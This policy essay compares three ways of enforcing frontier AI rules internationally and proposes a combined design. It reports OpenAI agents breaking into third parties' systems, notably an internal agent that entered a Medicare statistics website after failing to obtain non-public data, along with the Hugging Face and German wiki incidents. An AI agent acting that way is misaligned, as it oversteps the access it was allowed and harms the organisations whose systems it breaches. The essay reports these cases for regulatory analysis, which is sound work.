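Weak detection lowers the expected penalty for a breach. If a developer saves €60 million by skipping a test and risks a €600 million fine, it gains on average as long as the chance of being caught and fined is below 10 per cent.

Under a minimum standard modelled on TRIPS, governments would bring complaints against each other. A government that loses before a WTO panel gets a reasonable period to change its law. If it doesn't, the winner may raise tariffs or suspend other obligations, but only up to the value of its continuing loss. The loser normally owes nothing for harm done before then. The process often takes years, during which a developer might train several new models.

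The WTO has also been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. The United States, which accused the Appellate Body of exceeding its powers, blocked new appointments until too few members remained to hear a case. A government that loses before a panel can now block the ruling by appealing, because the panel's report has no legal force while the appeal is pending. The United States did so in October 2020, after a panel ruled against its tariffs on Chinese goods. WTO members promised to restore a working system by 2024 and missed the deadline.

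The EU, China, Japan, Britain and other WTO members have agreed to send appeals in their disputes to arbitrators. In July 2025 arbitrators ruled for the EU in a TRIPS case about Chinese court orders that stopped patent owners from suing abroad. The EU and China could therefore have a working court for disputes over a minimum standard for AI. The United States has not joined the arrangement.

Small countries have trouble using the penalties they win. Antigua and Barbuda won a case in 2005 against American restrictions on online gambling, and arbitrators later allowed it to suspend $21 million a year of its intellectual property obligations to the United States. Antigua did not suspend them, and the United States kept the restrictions.

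Fines under an extraterritorial law fall on the company that broke the rule. They work when the company has money or offices within the regulator's reach, which Clearview AI did not. They also require a regulator willing to act quickly, and critics say Ireland's was not.

A regulator can exclude a foreign company from a market without seizing anything. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy. It returned about four weeks later with an age check and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. In January 2025 the regulator ordered a block on DeepSeek, after the Chinese company had denied that European law applied to it. This order was less useful because, although the app disappeared from Italian app stores, Italians could still download DeepSeek's open-weight models.

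Excluding a model from a market also punishes its customers, so a regulator's threat to exclude it is less believable once hospitals and banks depend on the model than when few people use it.

### The American complaint

A government may retaliate when another country penalizes one of its companies. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and regulations that he considered unfair to American technology companies. That August he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules discriminated against American companies, and complained that such rules spared Chinese ones. In December, after the EU fined the social network X €120 million, his trade office named European companies, including the French AI developer Mistral, that could face fees or restrictions in return.

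The administration also put the complaint into trade deals:

- **EU.** In August 2025 the EU and the United States committed themselves to addressing "unjustified digital trade barriers". The European Commission maintained that its digital laws were not part of the deal.
- **South Korea.** In November 2025 it promised that its laws on digital services, including online platforms, would not discriminate against American companies.
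- **Malaysia and Indonesia.** In agreements signed in October 2025 and February 2026, they promised not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies.

The best evidence for the American side comes from the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest online platforms. Five of the first six companies the EU placed under its strictest rules were American. In 2021 Andreas Schwab, who led the European Parliament's work on the law, told the *Financial Times* that it should concentrate on the biggest American companies and not add a European one just to please President Biden. Legislators can word a threshold neutrally and still choose it with particular companies in mind.

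The EU replies that its thresholds are based on size, not nationality. The sixth company was the Chinese owner of TikTok, and the EU later added Booking, which is based in Amsterdam. This defence is stronger for the AI Act's compute threshold, because the research group Epoch AI estimated that Large 2, a model from the French company Mistral, used about twice the threshold amount. The maximum fine is the same share of worldwide turnover for each company, so it is larger for OpenAI than for Mistral.

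Enforcement will be a better test of the American complaint than the wording of the rules. The AI Office's first formal cases may be against OpenAI and Anthropic, which is reasonable because their models broke into other organisations' systems. If a Mistral model did the same and the office took no action, the complaint would be justified. The complaint is essentially about national treatment, so a treaty with that principle and an impartial court might help settle it.

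Trade threats can work even when the complaint is weak. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, a day before the first payments were due, because Trump had broken off trade talks over it. The EU kept fining American companies, including Google, which it fined €2.95 billion in September 2025. But the EU exported goods worth about €530 billion to the United States in 2024, so one extra percentage point of tariff would cost exporters and their American customers about €5.3 billion a year, far more than the €600 million maximum fine for an AI developer with €20 billion in revenue. Carmakers and wine producers would therefore have good reason to ask the Commission to be lenient with OpenAI.

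The Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law in force since 2023, allows the EU to restrict trade, services or intellectual property rights in response to economic coercion by other countries. The EU had not used the law by early 2026.

### Section 301 and the price of consent

In the 1980s and early 1990s the United States used the same kind of pressure to spread patent protection. Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974 allows the government to impose tariffs in response to foreign practices it considers unfair. In 1988 the United States put tariffs of 100 per cent on about $39 million of Brazilian goods because Brazil did not grant patents on medicines. It lifted them in 1990, after Brazil promised a patent law. In 1992, in a similar dispute, it ended duty-free treatment for about $60 million of Indian exports.

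Brazil and India led the opposition to including patents in the trade talks that produced TRIPS. Critics in developing countries say that their governments did not freely consent to rules they accepted under threat, and that the rules harmed poor patients. Dozens of drug companies sued South Africa in 1998 over a law that would have allowed cheaper medicines. They dropped the case in 2001 after an international outcry, and later that year WTO members declared that TRIPS should not stop governments from protecting public health.

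Supporters of minimum standards can answer that the WTO also restrained the United States. WTO members must take disputes over their WTO obligations to a panel before retaliating. When the EU challenged Section 301, a panel accepted the law in 1999 only because the American government had promised to wait for WTO rulings. For a country like Brazil, a common rule with a court was arguably better than facing American tariffs alone.

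That protection has since failed. The United States used Section 301 against China in 2018 without waiting for a ruling. Section 301 became more important in February 2026, when the Supreme Court decided that the emergency powers behind many of Trump's other tariffs did not authorise them.

### Who decides, and who can refuse?

Under national treatment, each legislature keeps control of its own rules, but people abroad have no say over the models that might harm them. A minimum standard gives every member a formal voice, but the governments with the largest markets and the most developers would write most of the text. The other governments would have to decide whether to accept it.

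Only Europeans elect the legislators who write EU law, so people elsewhere have no vote on rules that reach them. The EU's best reply is that every country decides what companies may sell in its own market, and a developer who dislikes the rules can stay out of that market. This is convincing when the EU requires a filter on the answers a model gives Europeans, but less so when it regulates tests run in California months before a sale. An unsafe test there could still harm people in Europe, however.

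The United States and China are likely to resist in different ways. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the United Nations that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, but that does not necessarily mean it would accept inspectors. Its Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement or judicial bodies without permission, which might stop a Chinese developer from answering European investigators.

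If the United States and China both refused to join a national treatment agreement, its promise of fair treatment would cover few developers. But the agreement would require so little of them that they would have little reason to refuse. Refusal by either would badly damage a minimum standard, since the other would be reluctant to accept limits that its main rival had escaped. An extraterritorial rule does not require either country to join, although both can make it difficult to enforce.

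Hardware checks would still need states' consent. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites with the agreement of the states concerned and cannot shut down a reactor remotely. Some proposals would let an authority disable chips remotely. Countries that import their chips will probably object, as Ansari notes, because a few chip-producing states, mainly the United States, would have control. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown might answer the objection, but nobody has designed such a system in detail.

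### Ranking the models

| | Detection | Punishment | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **National treatment** | Third | Third | First |
| **Minimum standard** | First, if it includes inspections | Second | Second |
| **Extraterritorial reach** | Second | First | Third |

A minimum standard can require a government to enter the offices of its own developers and let outsiders check the results. A European regulator has no power to enter offices in California. No AI treaty yet imposes this requirement, so as of December 2026 extraterritorial reach is the strongest model for enforcement in practice. The AI Office can already demand documents and fine a developer that refuses. National treatment is the weakest because equal treatment gives nobody a reason to look for unsafe conduct.

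Extraterritorial reach is the strongest of the three models on punishment, but only against companies with something to lose in the regulating country's market. A minimum standard could be stronger if members refused to trade with countries that broke the rules, much as ports detain substandard ships. Under national treatment, a government could complain that its developers faced unfair tests, but not that another country's developers faced no tests. A version of national treatment that protected foreign victims would let them sue, but only where local law already made the developer liable.

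The ranking of the models by consent is the least certain. A government that signs a minimum standard to escape tariffs has agreed only formally, and the standard then binds everyone in its territory. An extraterritorial law that governs only sales in the EU may interfere less with other countries' choices, even though they never agreed to it.

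## One set of frontier model rules under each of the three models

Most plans for regulating frontier models include some version of four duties: reporting serious incidents, testing for dangerous abilities before release, protecting a model's parameters (weights) from theft, and controlling internal deployment. The table shows each duty as a clause under each of the three regulatory models. Details such as the 72-hour deadline are only examples.

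| | National treatment | Minimum standard | Extraterritorial reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Report serious incidents** | A member's reporting rules must treat domestic and foreign developers equally, and give foreign victims the same notice as domestic ones. | Every member must make developers on its territory report a serious incident within 72 hours of discovering it, and must alert any country affected. | Anyone who sells AI here must tell our regulator within 72 hours of discovering a serious incident that affects people or systems here. |
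| **Test before release** | If a member requires tests, they must be the same for foreign and domestic models. | No member may let a developer release a frontier model until a qualified tester has checked it for an agreed list of dangerous abilities. | Nobody may offer a frontier model here until it has passed our tests. |
| **Protect the parameters** | A member's security rules must be no stricter for foreign developers than for domestic ones. | Every member must make developers on its territory protect every copy of a frontier model against well-funded thieves. | Anyone who offers a frontier model here must protect every copy of it, including copies abroad. |
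| **Control internal deployment** | A member must apply any limits equally to domestic and foreign-owned companies, and count danger to people in other member countries as if it arose at home. | Every member must make developers assess a frontier model and set up monitoring before they use it internally. | Anyone who sells any AI model here must assess and monitor every frontier model it uses internally, wherever it does so. |

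### Whom the clauses bind and protect

The national treatment clauses bind governments, and a government with no rules of its own already complies with most of them. The minimum standard also binds governments, but requires them to regulate every developer on their territory. The extraterritorial clauses bind developers directly.

Reporting an incident quickly mainly protects the victim, who can then repair the system and check what the intruder took. Under national treatment, a foreign victim gets no notice if the developer's home country doesn't require any. A minimum standard doesn't cover developers in countries outside the agreement, and an extraterritorial rule doesn't cover developers that sell nothing in the country they harm. None of the three models helps if the developer never notices the incident, or if a stranger is running an open-weight model on rented computers.

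Testing before release protects everyone the model might harm, provided the developer has to fix what the test finds. All three clauses depend on what counts as a release. If a developer lets 200 corporate partners use a model for six months and calls it a trial, a rule that applies only from the public launch comes too late. Defining release as the first use by anyone outside the company would be safer.

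Protecting the parameters also benefits people everywhere. The extraterritorial clause could achieve nearly as much as a minimum standard, because guarding only some copies does little good. But the clause would not cover a model the developer has not yet offered for sale, which may be the one most worth stealing. Security rules do little for an open-weight model once its developer has published the parameters, so the test before release matters more for those models.

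The clauses differ most on internal deployment. A highly capable model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). A rule that covered only models on sale would not have applied to it. The extraterritorial clause in the table covers a company's internal models if the company sells any model in the country, but it does not cover a laboratory that sells nothing there. The minimum standard covers such a laboratory if its government has joined. National treatment adds little where developers need no permit to use their own models.

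### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics website belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and took both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

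| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| **19 June** | The agent breaks into the website | 0 |
| **12 August** | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| **10 September** | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| **11 September** | Staff notice the email | 84 |
| **15 September** | Services Australia confirms the weakness in its website | 88 |
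| **About 19 September** | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent read personal information or patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that OpenAI's models had also entered the sites of three other Australian public bodies without authorisation that month.

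No existing rule clearly required OpenAI to warn Australia. The Australian government was still relying on voluntary AI standards in June and announced mandatory ones only in July. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* forecasts the legislation for early 2027. Australia's data-breach scheme requires organisations to report breaches of personal information they themselves hold, so it does not readily apply to an intruder that apparently took no personal information.

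It is unclear whether OpenAI's breach broke any Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Unauthorised access offences usually depend on what a person knew and intended, and OpenAI says the breach was unintentional. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), citing the *Guardian*, says the company will not face criminal penalties.

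California's SB 53 was in force, but it mostly covers incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The Medicare breach probably did not qualify. In Europe, the Commission thinks OpenAI should have reported the RubyGems incident under the AI Act, and it might take the same view of the Medicare breach. Either report would have gone to officials in California or Brussels, not to the people who had to repair the website.

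National treatment for developers would have changed nothing, because an Australian company whose agent did the same would also have had no duty to report it. Equal treatment of victims would have required OpenAI to warn Services Australia as promptly as American law required it to warn an American agency, but this would have helped only if American law set a deadline.

There is little evidence that OpenAI favoured American victims. It notifies an organisation when a model has bypassed the organisation's security controls or disrupted its services, and by 26 September it had notified more than 100. According to the law firm Sparke Helmore, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, an American company, on 21 July, but according to Nolan (2026) in *Fortune*, it confirmed that its agents had hijacked a German wiki only after Reuters reported it. However, the Hugging Face break-in was the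 most severe that OpenAI has found, which could explain the faster disclosure.

Equal treatment can also allow equally slow reporting. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 data breaches that Services Australia had reported to the privacy regulator. The agency reported 117 of them at least 50 days after learning of them. OpenAI sent its email about 29 days after recording the Medicare breach.

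A common minimum standard that gave developers 72 hours from discovery would have required a report by 15 August, and a 15-day limit would have required one by 27 August. Both dates are earlier than the actual report date of 10 September. But the longest delay, 54 days, came before OpenAI recorded the breach. A deadline that starts at discovery does not shorten that delay, and it gives developers a reason not to look for breaches. The standard would therefore also have to require developers to monitor agents that have internet access.

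Australia also lost time. OpenAI's email went unread for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived. Under a treaty, each government could name an office to answer such messages day and night, much as the Nordic convention had each country appoint an agency to look after its environmental interests.

The Australian government plans to regulate every frontier company that wants to operate in the country. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) lists six obligations, including reporting cybersecurity incidents, allowing independent assessment of models and maintaining security controls throughout development and deployment. Because these duties would apply to the company, they could cover an internal agent that Australians cannot buy. When a reporter asked whether the June breach would have violated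 the planned rules, Albanese did not answer directly.

The government has not yet said how large the penalties will be, and Australia is a much smaller market than the EU. If Australia provided 2 per cent of a developer's $20 billion in annual revenue, or $400 million a year, the developer would readily spend $5 million on incident reports to keep that business. But it might leave if Australian law delayed the internal use of a new model by six months, at a cost of $1 billion. A medium-sized market can therefore impose cheap duties on foreign developers but will struggle to impose expensive ones. Anna-Maria Arabia, who heads the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, thinks the regulator will be effective only if Australia joins the frontier AI supply chain, and she wants to attract the computing used to train models. Australia could then also inspect data centres on its own territory.

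The government is also considering a new criminal offence for companies that develop a harmful model and fail to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Because the offence would depend on harm rather than sales, it might reach a developer with no Australian customers, although punishing that developer could be as hard as collecting the fines imposed on Clearview AI.

Australia does not regard its own law as enough. Prime Minister Albanese has called for global safeguards (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*). The official review of the OpenAI Australia data breach was also meant to inform the country's work on common international standards for incident reports, according to the prime minister's department (PM&C, *Terms of Reference*).

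### Which duties need a common rule?

Researchers studying which parts of AI governance to internationalise consider whether harm crosses borders, whether companies could escape a strict rule by moving (regulatory arbitrage), whether some governments lack the means to regulate, and whether incompatible rules cause needless trouble. The table applies these criteria to the four duties.

| | Does harm cross borders? | Could developers escape by moving? | Do governments lack the means? | Do differing rules cause trouble? |
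|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Incident reports** | Often | Yes, but reports are too cheap to justify it | Some could not act on a warning | Yes, with many reports due within days |
| **Tests before release** | Yes | Only if the rule depends on location | Yes, since few have expert testers | Yes, with developers repeating similar tests |
| **Protecting parameters** | Yes | Yes, and strong security is expensive | Mostly a problem for host countries | Little, since the strictest rule usually satisfies the others |
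| **Internal deployment** | Yes | Yes, and without losing any customers | Mostly a problem for host countries | Little, since the host is usually the only regulator |

Harm can cross borders in every row, so that criterion alone would make all four duties international. The other columns show what kind of common rule each duty needs. For security and internal deployment, the developer's host country has to reach an adequate level. The case for a common rule is strongest for internal deployment, which is also the hardest to check.

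Governments need to agree on which model abilities are dangerous and how reliably a test must detect them, but each country can choose its own testing methods. For incident reports, governments need a shared form, a deadline and a list of contacts. Each country can set its own penalties.

Many other AI rules can stay entirely national. Australia's planned law will also deal with copyright and require data centres to use renewable energy. If another country chooses differently on these, its choice puts Australians in little physical danger. The same is true of most rules on discrimination in hiring or labels on chatbots.

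*Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) argues for compatible rules. It proposes that every AI system carry a machine-readable file with standard measurements of its bias, energy use and training data. Each country would still decide by law what is acceptable. The file does not cover any of the four duties, but a similar format for incident reports could let a developer fill in one form for 20 regulators.

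Wasi and colleagues compare this with ISO 27001, an international security standard that helped companies comply with the GDPR. They note that the comparison is limited because ISO 27001 covers how a company manages its security, whereas an AI standard has to cover how a model behaves, which can change when the model gets an unfamiliar question. Countries could therefore accept one another's security audits with more confidence than one another's tests for dangerous abilities.

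### A combined design

The earlier cases suggest a design that uses all three models. Governments would agree on a minimum standard that contained only the four duties and applied only to frontier models. Each government would enforce it against every developer on its territory, including those that sell nothing, and let outside inspectors check the results. Compute thresholds and lists of dangerous abilities would go in an annex that experts could revise quickly.

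A developer that met the standard would get equal treatment in every member's market. Members could adopt stricter rules as long as those rules also applied to their own companies. American developers would get some protection against the discrimination their government complains about, which would give the United States a reason to join.

Members would also recognise one another's tests. A member could test for additional dangers, but it could not make a developer repeat the common tests without a good reason, such as evidence that the original tester had been careless. This would save developers a lot of duplicated work, and smaller countries would not need to build a full testing service.

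Recognition is risky if developers can choose their tester. Suppose nine members' testers each catch 95 per cent of dangerous models and a tenth catches only 60 per cent. If every developer chose the tenth, the system would catch 60 per cent. If the members assigned testers at random, it would catch 91.5 per cent on average. They could also retest a sample of models and suspend a tester that missed too much. Finding enough experts might be harder than designing the procedure. When Australia announced its regulator, the head of the Australian Computer Society asked where the plan covered the people needed to do the work.

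Developers from countries outside the agreement could sell to members only if they let a recognised tester check that they met the same four duties, including for models they used internally. This condition resembles the "no more favourable treatment" that ports give ships from non-member states. It also borrows from the global minimum tax, under which other countries act only if the home government does not. Members would judge each developer separately, instead of certifying whole countries as Trager and colleagues propose, so a careful company would not suffer for its government's refusal to join.

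Pooling markets strengthens the condition. A developer that would leave the EU rather than spend €200 million on compliance might stay if the members' markets together were worth €500 million in profit to it. Members could also apply the condition to government purchases. Wasi and colleagues give the example of the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components, which became a common requirement through American government purchasing, without a treaty.

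Under this design, if the United States had been a member in June, OpenAI would have had to monitor the agent and report the breach to an American regulator within 72 hours of discovering it. The regulator would then have alerted the Australian contact office. If the United States had stayed out, OpenAI would have had to report directly to Australia as a condition of selling there.

### Where the design could fail

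A major AI power might refuse to join. If the United States stayed out, members would have to threaten to exclude American models that many of their hospitals and companies already use. The American government might retaliate with tariffs, and members might then exempt American developers, as governments did with the global minimum tax. The tax exemption was at least based on the United States' own minimum taxes. Members could likewise base an exemption for AI developers on the forthcoming American standards for companies' internal controls, if they turn out to be strict enough. But the companies' commitments are voluntary, so they could end without a vote in Congress.

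If China stayed out, the American government would hesitate to accept limits too. The members might still agree on incident reports, since a shared reporting system is useful even when some countries are missing and reveals few technical secrets. It would be much harder to keep strict limits on internal deployment.

The largest developers might also write the standard to suit themselves. Governments depend on these companies' expertise, and Wasi and colleagues warn that technical standards can become trade barriers when established companies control them. A standard can be expensive for newcomers and still require little of the leading developers. For instance, it might require hundreds of pages of documents but let developers decide for themselves whether a model is safe to use internally.

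OpenAI's search for other incidents shows how costs could shut out smaller companies. The search uses about 7,000 specialised chips to examine around 50 petabytes of records and costs more than half a million dollars a day. A smaller developer has fewer records, so a fair rule would specify what a search must be able to find and let the cost vary with the number of records. Giving votes on the annex to independent testers and countries without frontier developers would make it harder for the largest companies to control the annex. But a majority without developers could set rules so strict that the countries that host them left.

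Finally, some models may never be for sale. A state laboratory in a country outside the agreement could ignore the market-access condition, and so could a start-up there that is funded by investors while it builds a single very capable model. Chip controls might still constrain such developers, but only if the few countries able to impose them helped.

Military models are another gap. Governments would probably insist on excluding them, as Trager and colleagues' plan does. A developer could then move its most dangerous work under a defence contract, where neither inspectors nor foreign customers would have any say.
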